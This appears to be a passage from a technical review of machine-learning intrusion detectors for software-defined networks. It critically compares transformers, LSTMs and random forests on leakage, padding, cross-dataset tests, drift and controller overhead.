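Some published transformers received a single item as input rather than a sequence. Moczkodan and Ragab examined a 2025 model by Liu and colleagues that combined a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer, with a reported accuracy of 99.20 per cent on CIC-IDS2017. The code packed each flow into one item before passing it to the LSTM and the transformer, so the sequence length was one.

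With one item, attention cannot compare anything. The weight the item places on itself is exp(*q·k*/√*d*) divided by the same number, which is always 1. The output is just the item's value *v*, whatever the query and key are. What remains is an ordinary neural network with some unused parameters. It may classify single flows well, but its accuracy is no evidence that attention helps to relate flows to one another. (Models such as TabTransformer, whose items are features, do not have this problem.)

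Moczkodan and Ragab found the same design in a 2023 model by Yao and colleagues, which reached 91.06 per cent. They also found that Liu and colleagues' class sizes do not match the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. For example, Liu and colleagues list 514 flows for the Heartbleed attack, but the dataset has 11.

FlowTransformer (Manocchio and colleagues, 2024) is a framework for building flow detectors from interchangeable parts. It was an early attempt to study these design choices systematically. According to Moczkodan and Ragab, performance in its experiments depended mostly on the classification head, the final part that turns the transformer's output into a prediction. The study did not compare transformers with classical models such as random forests, so it could not show whether network operators needed a transformer.

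### Nine models on windows of 20 flows

Moczkodan and Ragab designed their own test so that the attention mechanism would process a real sequence of flows. They grouped the flows in CIC-IDS2017 by source and destination address, ports and protocol, and called each group a conversation. They then sorted each conversation by time and cut it into windows of 20 consecutive flows. Each model classified the last flow in the window as benign or as one of 12 types of attack.

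Moczkodan and Ragab compared nine models and trained each deep-learning model on about 504,000 windows. Four models used only the last flow in each window: a random forest, a linear classifier, a small neural network and a convolutional network that treats the features as an image. Five used the whole window: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler recurrent network), a one-dimensional convolutional network, and a larger and a smaller transformer. The researchers ran every model with three random seeds, which affect the starting weights among other things, and averaged the results.

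They first split the windows at random, as most earlier studies had. Neighbouring windows in a conversation share 19 of their 20 flows, so a test window can be nearly identical to a training window. This overlap, called leakage, makes the score look better than it is. To prevent it, they ran a second test that kept all windows from each conversation on the same side of the split.

A third test used the first 80 per cent of the week for training and the rest for testing. Because the attacks followed a daily timetable, only two of the 13 classes appeared in the test period. Every model got a macro-F1 of about 0.5, so the test could not show which models were better.

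About 73 per cent of the windows came from conversations with fewer than 20 flows and needed padding. In the main random-split test, Moczkodan and Ragab repeated the last real flow until the window was full. In the test on unseen conversations, they filled the empty places with zeros and masked them so the model ignored them. They also ran the random split with masked zeros to separate the effect of the padding from that of the split.

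| Macro-F1 | Random split, last flow repeated | Random split, masked zeros | Unseen conversations, masked zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.77 | – | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GRU | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1D convolutional network | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Smaller transformer | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On the random split, the transformer tied with the LSTM in macro-F1, and the forest was only 0.007 behind despite reading one flow instead of 20. The top five models were within 0.022 of one another. Such small gaps mean little, because macro-F1 gives tiny classes the same weight as large ones. The SQL injection class had only 16 windows. If a model's F1 score on that class changes by 0.3, its macro-F1 changes by 0.023, more than the gap between the first and fifth models.

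On unseen conversations, the forest scored highest, at 0.78, while the transformer's score dropped to 0.55. The transformer's false-alarm rate rose from 0.04 to 2.7 per cent, while the forest's stayed close to 0.15 per cent. The transformer also stopped detecting two kinds of web attack altogether.

The LSTM, the GRU and the convolutional network held up on average, but their recall for botnet traffic fell from 0.80 to 0.22. The LSTM's respectable average of 0.75 is therefore a poor guide for an operator worried about infected machines.

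Splitting the data by conversation is also a fairly mild test, because one attack run can produce thousands of conversations that differ only in a port number, and these can still fall on both sides of the split. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reports that flows from the same user in CIC-IDS2017 are very similar, and concludes that the usual procedure puts correlated data in both training and test sets. Good results on this test therefore do not guarantee good results on another network.

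### Why padding caused most of the drop

With masked zeros, the transformer scored 0.53 on the random split and 0.55 on unseen conversations, so keeping conversations separate did not measurably lower its score. Changing the padding while using the same split lowered it by 0.24.

Moczkodan and Ragab explain that the repeated flow is a strong cue for attention. Suppose a conversation has three flows, A, B and C, and the model must classify C. With repeated padding, the window contains A, B and 18 copies of C. Even if attention gave every entry equal weight, 90 per cent of the average would come from C. With masked zeros, C would contribute only a third, so the transformer has to learn to pick it out.

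Padding with zeros also makes the position of C, the flow to classify, vary between windows. Repeating the last flow means that the 20th place always holds C, but when zeros follow the real flows, C may be third in one window and eleventh in the next. This doesn't affect an LSTM, because it reads the flows in order and skips the masked places, so it always finishes on C. Putting the zeros at the start of the window would keep C in 20th place for the transformer too, but Moczkodan and Ragab did not try this.

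Their results therefore don't rule out a simple fix, such as padding with repeats of the last flow. A live detector could do this because it requires no future information. All the tests on unseen conversations used masked zeros, so the transformer's performance there with repeated flows is unknown. The split had little effect, so the score might have stayed near 0.78. The rise in false alarms is harder to attribute, because that comparison changed both the padding and the split.

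The transformer also seems to have trained unreliably. Its recall for password guessing over SSH, a remote login protocol, fell from 1.00 to 0.66 when averaged over three runs, and the smaller transformer's fell to 0.33. Averages near two-thirds and one-third suggest that each run either learned to recognise the attack or missed it completely. Each flow passed through a small convolutional network before reaching the transformer, while the LSTM read the features directly. Moczkodan and Ragab acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the transformer's sensitivity.

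### The transformer's best result

On windows with 20 real flows and no padding, the transformer had the highest macro-F1 of any model that read windows, at 0.89. The GRU scored 0.86, the LSTM 0.85 and the convolutional network 0.82. The transformer also gained the most from longer windows. In a separate experiment on the random split, its score rose from 0.57 with 5 flows to 0.75 with 20, while the LSTM's rose from 0.66 to 0.78. Moczkodan and Ragab conclude that the transformer depends heavily on its input and is not a weak design.

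The 0.89 needs to be read with some caution. It comes from the random split, and leakage is likely to be worst in full windows because only long conversations produce overlapping windows. The test also covered nine classes instead of 13, since four attack types rarely had 20 flows in one conversation. One of the missing classes, Infiltration, was almost undetectable for every model. Dropping Infiltration alone would raise the transformer's original average from 0.78 to about 0.84 without any improvement in detection.

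The way Moczkodan and Ragab grouped flows into conversations may also have put the transformer at a disadvantage. They justify using windows by citing attacks that spread over many flows, such as port scans and repeated login attempts. But each probe in a port scan goes to a different port, and each login attempt usually comes from a new source port. Grouping by ports puts these flows in separate conversations, so the model doesn't receive them together.

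A conversation defined this way would also not normally contain several flows, since packets with the same addresses, ports and protocol usually form one flow. However, CICFlowMeter starts a new record when a flow exceeds 120 seconds or after the first FIN. Moczkodan and Ragab used the original dataset, so many of their two-flow conversations are probably a connection and its TCP appendix. Grouping flows by source address in a corrected dataset would test attention more fairly.

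### Inference time per window

Three studies timed transformers against simpler models, on different hardware and with different inputs.

| Study | Hardware | Transformer | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moczkodan and Ragab | A100 graphics processor, 128 windows at a time (forest on an ordinary processor) | 1.73 ms | 0.13 ms | 0.27 ms |
| Joshi and Gurusamy | Workstation with A6000 graphics processors | 8 ms | 20 ms | 12 ms |
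| Di Gennaro | Ordinary processor, 60-second windows | 16–22 ms | 9–11 ms | – |

The transformer was slower than the LSTM in two of the studies and faster in the third. Joshi and Gurusamy attribute their result to the transformer's parallel computation. Speed also depends on the size of each model and how well the software uses the hardware, so these rankings cannot be assumed to hold in general.

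Moczkodan and Ragab report latency averaged over a batch, not the delay for a single flow. The LSTM's average of 0.13 ms corresponds to about 17 ms per batch, compared with 220 ms for the transformer. A controller that ran the model on one window would wait less than the batch time but more than the average. Few controllers have an A100, and Moczkodan and Ragab note that the ranking could change on an ordinary processor.

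### Autoencoders on KRONOS-SDN

Di Gennaro compared a transformer with three other designs on KRONOS-SDN, this time training only on benign traffic. All four models were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained this way tends to reproduce unfamiliar traffic badly, and a large error triggers an alarm.

For each pair of communicating addresses, the detector calculated eight statistics every second, such as packets per second and average packet size. Di Gennaro trained each model on windows of 60 and 120 seconds of these statistics, with two training schedules for each length, so the table gives the range over four runs.

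| Autoencoder | Recall | False-alarm rate | Inference per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 98.9–99.7% | 3.8–4.5% | 1.0–1.5 ms |
| LSTM | 100% | 3.7–7.0% | 9–20 ms |
| Convolutional network | 58–100% | 3.0–4.8% | 13–28 ms |
| Transformer | 66–91% | 3.0–3.4% | 16–41 ms |

The transformer had fairly low false-alarm rates in all four runs but missed far more attacks than the plain network or the LSTM. Changing only the training schedule lowered its recall on 60-second windows from 91 to 66 per cent. Di Gennaro chose the plain network for later work because it was consistently accurate and at least ten times as fast as the transformer.

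The plain network processes each second separately, and the anomaly score uses only the error for the last second of the window, so the previous 59 seconds do not affect its result. On this task, it still did better than a model designed to find long-range patterns. A more flexible autoencoder may also learn to reproduce attack traffic, which would lower its reconstruction error on attacks.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the transformer. Di Gennaro gave all the models the same training schedules, chosen by watching how the convolutional network learned, and did not tune each model separately. The transformer scores a random attack window above a random benign one 98.2 to 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent for the plain network and the LSTM, so much of the difference in recall may come from where the alarm threshold fell. Di Gennaro set each model's threshold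 so that 0.5 per cent of benign training windows would trigger an alarm, but the actual false-alarm rates were 6 to 14 times higher.

The LSTM's perfect recall is suspicious because Di Gennaro labelled every window that ended during an attack as malicious, regardless of which addresses it described. If an office computer was downloading a file during a flood, its window counted as an attack, and flagging it counted as a correct detection. The LSTM missed at most five of roughly 240,000 such windows in any run. If legitimate users were active at those times, it must have flagged nearly all of their windows, and a controller acting on its output would have blocked those users.

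The detector also cannot classify a new pair of addresses until it has filled a window, which takes at least a minute. Each active pair then produces a new window every second. In the fastest configuration, the transformer processed about 66 windows a second, excluding time spent in the rest of the pipeline, so it could keep up with roughly 66 active pairs. The plain network could handle about 2,200 active pairs.

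In a later experiment, Di Gennaro used the controller measurements to adjust the plain network's alarm threshold, lowering it when the controller's computer showed signs of stress. This reduced false alarms by 28 per cent and missed attacks by 34 per cent compared with a fixed threshold. The experiment depended on the controller measurements and could not have been done with InSDN or CIC-IDS2017.

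### Pretrained traffic transformers

Another approach is to train a transformer on large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then adapt it to a specific task with a smaller labelled set. This could suit SDN, where labelled attacks are scarce. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) describes several such models. ET-BERT splits bursts of traffic into tokens, much as a language model splits text. YaTC arranges a flow's data in a grid and learns to fill in hidden parts. TrafficFormer adds training tasks based on the order and direction of packets.

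Language models can learn by predicting missing words because the surrounding words provide clues. Good encryption makes bytes look random, so there may be little to learn from the encrypted part of a packet. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites earlier work that found the pretrained representations weak and the published accuracy inflated by leakage. The leakage arose when researchers split the data by packet, which let packets from the same connection appear in both training and test sets. A model could then score well by recognising the connection instead of the kind of traffic.

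*Traffic-CBM* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. It removes metadata that would give away the label, then tests ET-BERT, YaTC and TrafficFormer alongside older methods on six datasets, with the same split for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but in most of the datasets the model has to identify an application or service, not an attack. The procedure also discards flows with fewer than three packets, which would remove most of a packet-in flood.

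## Tests on unfamiliar networks and attacks

A deployed detector has to classify traffic that differs from its training data. It may run on a different network, with other devices, applications and measuring tools, and the traffic on that network changes over time. Attackers may also use methods that the training data does not include.

To test a detector on an unfamiliar network, researchers train it on one dataset and test it on another. To test it on later traffic, they train it on the earlier part of a recording and test it on the rest. To test it on a new type of attack, they leave that type out of the training data and measure how often the detector flags it.

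Some papers use "generalisation" more loosely. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports "cross-dataset generalization" because its system reached 99.84 per cent accuracy on one dataset and 95.30 per cent on another. However, the developers adjusted the training for each dataset by changing the oversampling and loss weighting. The result suggests that the same design can be trained for a second network, but it does not show that a detector trained on the first would work there.

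### Moving a detector to another network

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained random forests on two datasets: UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset, and TON_IoT, which comes from connected devices and industrial equipment. Forests trained and tested on the same dataset reached 95.1 per cent accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8 per cent on TON_IoT. Accuracy fell to 38.1 per cent when a forest trained on UNSW-NB15 was tested on TON_IoT, and to 39.5 per cent in the reverse test.

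Both cross-dataset results are worse than random guessing. The published scores imply that the forest tested on TON_IoT flagged 38 per cent of attacks and about 62 per cent of benign flows, so a flagged flow was less likely to be an attack than an unflagged one. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had a much higher accuracy of 77.8 per cent on the same test, but only because it flagged practically everything and about 78 per cent of the test records were attacks. A controller acting on its output would have blocked nearly all legitimate traffic.

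Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial testbed, then tested the models on two other datasets without retraining. The last column below gives the F1 score of a detector that flags everything.

| Test data | Share of attacks | F1 of the four models | F1 from flagging everything |
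|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (training network) | 50% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Gotham | 10.6% | 0.18–0.28 | 0.19 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 0.09–0.13 | 0.14 |

No model beat this trivial baseline on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The decision tree caught 98 per cent of the attacks but also flagged about 99 per cent of the benign traffic. An LSTM did best on Gotham, catching 61 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 34 per cent.

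Hakim and colleagues also tested the models on samples they describe as balanced, where WUSTL-IIoT-2021 looked easier than Gotham. They conclude that class balance can reverse which network seems harder. However, their scores imply that attacks made up about 37 per cent of the WUSTL-IIoT-2021 sample and only 10 per cent of the Gotham one. F1 tends to rise with the share of attacks, so this difference probably explains the reversal.

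In *BRIDGE and TCH-Net*, Bhilwarawala, Rongmei and colleagues (2026) combined five datasets, then held out each in turn for testing while training on the other four. Their model, TCH-Net, applies convolutional, recurrent and transformer layers to windows of 32 records. Its mean F1 score was 0.56 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.83 in the main evaluation, which used data from all five datasets for both training and testing.

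TCH-Net's mean F1 score of 0.56 on unfamiliar datasets is lower than a model with no ability to detect attacks can score. On two of these datasets, TCH-Net had an F1 score of 0.60 but a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0. This coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts have no relationship to the labels, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. A detector that flags every window gets the same two scores if 43 per cent of the windows are attacks. In a separate experiment, a version of TCH-Net that received only the identity of the dataset and the type of device also had an F1 score of 0.60.

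With CIC-IDS2017 held out, the coefficient was −0.55, so TCH-Net tended to flag benign traffic and pass attacks. Bhilwarawala and colleagues attribute this to the loss of CIC-IDS2017, which supplied 28 per cent of the training sequences. But a smaller training set would normally bring the results closer to chance rather than reverse them. More likely, some pattern that indicates attacks in the other datasets is typical of benign traffic in this one.

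### Mismatched features and labels

Some of these drops may come from how researchers combine datasets. Hossain and colleagues used all features when they trained and tested on the same dataset, but only the seven shared features when they tested across datasets. They do not report a same-dataset score with just those seven, so some of the drop may come from the missing features. They also converted protocol and service names into numbers without saying whether both datasets used the same codes. If the code for TCP in one dataset meant UDP in the other, a forest would fail even on identical traffic.

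Bhilwarawala and colleagues defined 46 common features and entered zero for any feature a dataset lacked. One dataset supplies only seven of the 46. A zero can therefore mean either "no packets" or "not measured", and a model can learn to recognise a dataset by which features are zero.

Hakim and colleagues controlled for this better by using the same 16 inputs in every test. The models scored 0.97 on the training network with those inputs, so a lack of features cannot explain the drop. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 has no TCP flags, so they set those inputs to zero, but the flags had little influence on the two models they examined. Performance also collapsed on Gotham, which does include the flags.

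Port numbers were the main problem. Hakim and colleagues had grouped ports into four categories to stop the models from memorising individual ports, but the decision tree still relied most on the category for a missing destination port. This category appeared in 40.5 per cent of attack traffic on the training network but in only 0.42 per cent on Gotham and 0.09 per cent on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. TCP packets always have a destination port field, and the training data contained too little non-TCP traffic to account for the 40.5 per cent. Many of these records therefore probably reflect gaps in the data or an attack tool that used port 0, and either way the tree had learned a pattern specific to the testbed.

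Labels can also differ. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* treats the "attempted" attacks in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 as benign, whereas the original dataset labels them as attacks. The same verdict on one of these flows would therefore be correct under one scheme and wrong under the other.

A fairer test would process raw packets from both networks with the same flow meter and settings, apply one labelling rule, and report the same-network score with the reduced features. Mismatched measurements still matter in practice, because operators will have the same problem if their flow meter differs from the one used in training.

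### SDN settings that change the features

In SDN, a configuration change can alter a detector's inputs even if the users' traffic stays the same. If a host sends 100 packets a second, a detector that polls every second counts 100 packets per poll, but one that polls every five seconds counts 500. A model that learned at the shorter interval to treat more than 300 packets per poll as an attack will flag the host after a switch to the longer one. Converting counts to rates solves this case, but a burst of 300 packets within one second still averages 300 packets a second at the shorter interval and 60 at the longer one.

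Rule timeouts have a similar effect. If a sensor sends one packet every 20 seconds and the switch deletes idle rules after 10 seconds, each packet causes a table miss and starts a new one-packet flow, a pattern that could easily resemble a scan. With a 30-second timeout, the same packets form one long flow.

Conventional flow meters have the same weakness. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) gives typical idle timeouts of 15–30 seconds for busy networks and 60–120 seconds for quieter ones. It warns that short timeouts can split a session, while long ones can merge separate sessions. On the Czech research network described in *CESNET-TimeSeries24* (2024), the meter also exports a record every five minutes for each connection that remains open, so a two-hour transfer produces about 24 records.

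Operators have good reason to shorten a flow meter's timeout. *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023) points out that denial-of-service traffic typically lacks the closing FIN flag, so the meter exports the flow only after a timeout of 30 to 120 seconds. A shorter timeout speeds up detection but gives the model different features from those it was trained on.

Topology affects flow statistics because each switch on a flow's path counts its packets. If a flow crosses three switches, a detector that adds their counters will triple the packet count, and rerouting the flow over two switches will reduce the total by a third. A new forwarding application may also install broader rules that combine several flows in one counter.

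To check for these effects without labelling any traffic, operators can replay the same recording under the old and new settings and compare the verdicts. Any difference comes from the settings, although the comparison does not show which verdict is correct.

### Traffic from later days and years

Drift over a few days seems to reduce performance only slightly. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* trained models on the earliest 70 per cent of each attack family and of the benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017, then tested them on the rest. A random forest still caught 99.5 per cent of attacks, and a convolutional network caught 96.2 per cent, down from 99.9. The false-alarm rate rose from about 1 per cent to between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent, which would matter more to users than the drop in detection. Splitting the data by time lowered TCH-Net's F1 score by only 0.009, in a single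 run. These recordings come from short, scripted experiments, so they provide little evidence of how a detector performs over longer periods.

*MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) covers a much longer period, with about three million flows from each of January 2011, 2016 and 2021, all from a real backbone link between Japan and the United States. Tree-based models did well on traffic from the same period but much worse on traffic from other years. The performance of a neural network with convolutional and recurrent layers fell less. Of the studies here, this one gives the strongest evidence that simple models do not always stay accurate over time.

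The labels in that dataset come from four automatic anomaly detectors rather than known attacks, so part of the apparent ageing may reflect changes in what those detectors flagged. Schraven and colleagues did not test a transformer.

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) uses a test closer to deployment. It takes several consecutive months of traffic from a large company in early 2026 and treats the earlier months as historical data and the later ones as new data. Both the benign traffic and the attacks changed over this period, as they would for a deployed detector.

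### Attacks absent from training

Di Gennaro, Giuliani and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Unknown Attack Detection*, tested a two-stage detector on KRONOS-SDN, the dataset from an emulated company network. A convolutional network trained on labelled attacks classifies each flow. An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic then checks the flows that the first stage classifies as benign. It raises an alarm if a flow's reconstruction error is higher than that of 95 per cent of benign training flows. The researchers removed each of 17 attack types in turn from the first stage's training data. The table gives recall for six of them.

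| Held-out attack | Autoencoder alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Full port scan | 0.04% | 99.98% |
| Password guessing over HTTP | 4.8% | 100% |
| DNS amplification | 6.9% | 85.2% |
| Slowloris (slow HTTP requests) | 100% | 100% |
| Denial of service against OpenFlow | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Password guessing over SSH | 1.7% | 6.2% |

Recall was at least 84 per cent for every attack type except password guessing over SSH. Di Gennaro and colleagues attribute this exception to the attack's similarity to benign traffic. The false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent, which would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million daily benign flows.

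Many of the held-out attacks were closely related to attacks in the training data. When the researchers removed the full port scan, for example, several other scans remained, and the convolutional network still detected nearly all of the full scan. The autoencoder was essential for detecting Slowloris and the OpenFlow attack, which the first stage missed completely. Di Gennaro and colleagues plan to hold out whole families of related attacks in future work.

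*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tests four models on familiar and unfamiliar attack families in the corrected CIC-IDS2017: a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors), a convolutional network and a transformer that treats each feature of a flow as a separate item. All four caught at least 99.9 per cent of attacks from familiar families. The table gives their recall for unfamiliar families, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

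| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source denial of service | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Botnet | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Web attack | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Mean | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

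The results varied greatly between training runs. The transformer caught 88 per cent of botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The forest caught more than 80 per cent of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. An operator who trained a model once could not know whether that run had produced a good detector or a poor one. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, mean recall was 83 per cent for the forest, 71 for XGBoost and 29 for the convolutional network. That experiment did not include the transformer.

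An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic caught just 4.6 per cent of attacks at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, because unusual but harmless flows accounted for most of the permitted false alarms. The autoencoder on KRONOS-SDN was allowed a false-alarm rate five times as high, which may explain some of its better results.

### Do transformers transfer better?

Bhilwarawala and colleagues ran the held-out-dataset test on five simpler neural networks as well as TCH-Net.

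| Model | F1, all datasets in training | Mean F1, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| LSTM (reads in both directions) | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| GRU (reads in both directions) | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional network | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The transformer had the highest score of the five on familiar datasets and nearly the lowest on unfamiliar ones. The standard deviations on the unfamiliar datasets were between 0.24 and 0.31, so the ranking there means little. Bhilwarawala and colleagues left random forests and XGBoost out of this test because they had scored lower on familiar data. This was unfortunate, because performance on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data.

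Shah, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, tested transformers across three datasets without retraining them. Building each window from a single communication session, rather than from all flows in time order, more than doubled macro-F1 within a dataset but raised the average macro-F1 across datasets only from 0.414 to 0.423. Making the model about five times larger did not improve performance within a dataset. They did not run the cross-dataset test on a simpler model.

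There is therefore no good evidence that transformers transfer better. The only direct comparison with a random forest used unfamiliar attack families, and the forest did much better. The transformer in that test processed single flows and trained for only ten epochs (passes through the data), so the result may not apply to a well-tuned model that processes windows. None of these studies compares such a model with a forest on an unfamiliar network.

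### Retraining and drift alarms

Retraining on local data can help, but the amount needed depends on the model. Hakim and colleagues updated their models with labelled records from Gotham. The LSTM's F1 score reached 0.59 with 2,961 records, then fell to 0.43 with 14,805. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 records, when its score rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The small feed-forward network improved little, and the convolutional network did not improve.

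The comparison is uneven because the tree was trained on the old and new data together, while the neural networks were trained only on the new data. If an analyst needed 30 seconds to label each record, 2,961 records would take about 25 hours and 14,805 would take about 123 hours. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to insert misleading examples.

A drift alarm can indicate when retraining is worth this effort. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to old and new traffic. If a statistical test shows that the distributions differ, the method selects a representative sample for adapting the model. The alarm itself needs no labels, but it cannot make the comparison until enough new traffic has arrived.

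An alarm that monitors a model's output probabilities can miss important changes. If the model confidently classifies a new password-guessing attack as benign, those probabilities may hardly change. The alarm may also respond to harmless changes, such as the start of the working day, unless the reference data include them.

### Calibrated confidence and abstention

A detector's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the flows it rates 90 per cent likely to be attacks are attacks. A model can be poorly calibrated and still rank attacks above benign traffic. On one held-out dataset, TCH-Net scored a random attack higher than a random benign window 82 per cent of the time, yet its verdicts had no correlation with the labels. Choosing a new threshold from a small local sample might have made it useful without retraining.

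In *VX-One* (2026), recalibration cut the average gap between the model's confidence and the observed frequencies from 0.127 to 0.029 on a day with a distributed denial-of-service attack. But the recalibration used labels from that same day, which an operator would not have in time. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that the earlier work it reviews on transformer-based detectors did not address whether the detectors' confidence scores remain valid when traffic changes.

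A detector with usable confidence scores could abstain on uncertain cases. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a layer that can be added to any classifier to pass uncertain alerts to an analyst. But unfamiliar inputs do not always produce low confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a study of machine learning in general, found that as the data moved further from the training data, abstention became less effective and models became "over-confidently wrong".

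The experiments with unfamiliar attack families support the same conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* retrained the tree models to identify attack types and flagged traffic they classified as benign with low confidence. With the false-alarm rate still set to 1 per cent, mean recall rose from 40 to 53 per cent for XGBoost but fell from 76 to 67 per cent for the forest.

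Human review is also slow. If a detector abstained on 1 per cent of a million flows a day, analysts would have 10,000 cases to examine, which at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours of work a day. A flooding attack could also overwhelm a server before anyone examined the first case.

The controller therefore needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. *Safeguard* proposes limiting a learned model with fixed rules, which could apply here. For example, the controller could cap the rate of new connections from a host with unfamiliar traffic instead of blocking the host. This needs no labels and adds almost no delay, but it would do little against slow password guessing, the attack that the two-stage detector on KRONOS-SDN missed most often.

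## Measurements on running controllers

Researchers measure a detector's effect on a controller by comparing the controller's performance with and without the detector running. Two such studies seem to disagree. In 2020, Tang and colleagues found that DeepIDS reduced the throughput of the POX controller by about 4 per cent, and concluded that the detector was practical. In 2026, *End-to-End Performance Analysis of an Intelligent Zero-Trust Framework for SDN* reported that a detector pushed a Ryu controller's processor use above 90 per cent during a flood, and warned that the detector itself could bring the controller down.

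### DeepIDS and Cbench

Tang and colleagues tested two models in DeepIDS, which polls the switches once a second: a plain neural network with only 82 parameters, and a GRU with layers of the same size. The plain network reached about 81 per cent accuracy on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, and the GRU reached about 90 per cent.

The researchers loaded the controller with Cbench, a standard benchmark that simulates a set of OpenFlow switches. In throughput mode, the switches send packet-ins continuously and Cbench counts the controller's responses per second. In latency mode, each switch sends one packet-in and waits for the response before sending another. The tests used 8 to 256 switches, each with 1,000 source addresses, while POX ran a simple forwarding application.

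| | POX alone | With plain network | With GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput lost (8 switches) | – | 3% | 3.4% |
| Latency added (256 switches) | – | 2.6% | 4% |
| Processor use | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| Memory use | 7.5% | 8.2% | 10.5% |

DeepIDS reduced throughput by about 4 per cent on average across all network sizes. For comparison, the throughput of POX without DeepIDS fell by 5 per cent, from 4,852 to 4,607 responses a second, when the number of switches rose from 8 to 256.

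Averages like these can hide pauses. POX runs at full capacity in throughput mode, so a 4 per cent loss means that polling and classification took roughly 40 ms of every second. If DeepIDS does this work in one uninterrupted block after each poll, a packet-in could wait up to 40 ms for a response that normally takes POX about 0.2 ms. Tang and colleagues do not report the slowest response times.

The test also sent no malicious traffic across the network and did not measure whether DeepIDS detected or blocked anything, although Cbench sends packet-ins as fast as a flood might. The published pseudocode for blocking sends a packet-out, which handles only one packet, whereas the text describes a new flow rule. The processor figures probably come from an even lighter load, since a saturated POX would keep one of the machine's three cores busy, or 33 per cent of the total.

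It is unclear how many flows the models classified during the test. Cbench's switches exchange messages with the controller but forward no traffic, so they may have had few flow counters to report. The test also included a third detector, a support vector machine (SVM). On NSL-KDD, the SVM took 30 minutes to classify 22,544 records, or 80 ms each. In the controller, it reduced throughput by about 6.4 per cent, which corresponds to 64 ms of work a second. Unless the SVM ran on a separate core, it could have classified less than one record a second.

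If so, polling accounts for most of the 4 per cent. The NSL-KDD timings work out at 0.036 ms per record for the plain network and 0.18 ms for the GRU. If a poll returned 1,000 flows, the plain network would take about 36 ms to process them and the GRU about 180 ms. The plain network's load would still be acceptable, but the GRU would take up nearly a fifth of the controller's time.

### IZTSDN in Ryu

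As a "zero-trust" system, IZTSDN checks every user before granting access and continues to monitor them afterwards. It first calculates a trust score from the user's past behaviour. A neural model called CALSeq2Seq then checks the user's traffic for attacks. CALSeq2Seq contains an attention layer but is not a pure transformer. A convolutional layer extracts patterns from 32 flow features, attention relates them to one another, and an LSTM encoder and decoder process the result step by step.

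In the 2026 study, Alayed, Tahir and Hassan ran Ryu on a virtual machine with four processor cores and no graphics processor. They emulated networks of 4 to 64 nodes, counting switches and hosts. CALSeq2Seq, the detector used in the earlier calculations, classifies 42 flows a second (24 ms each) in isolation. In the study, it ran as a blocking call in the packet-in handler and classified one flow per call.

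| Condition | Latency |
|---|---|
| Ryu without IZTSDN | 2.5 ms |
| IZTSDN, normal traffic (mean) | 83 ms |
| IZTSDN, flood, 64 nodes (mean) | 235 ms |
| IZTSDN, flood, 64 nodes (99th percentile) | 528 ms |

The 235 ms total consists of 45 ms for the trust check, 178 ms for detection and about 12 ms to install the blocking rule. Alayed and colleagues point out that the trust check happens before a connection and detection happens after it, so no single packet waits for all three. The time to enforcement, which covers detection and rule installation, was therefore about 190 ms.

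The increase from 83 to 235 ms also mixes the effect of the flood with that of network size. In the tests under attack, the four-node network had a mean latency of 60.9 ms, lower than the "normal" 83 ms, so the 83 ms must come from a larger network.

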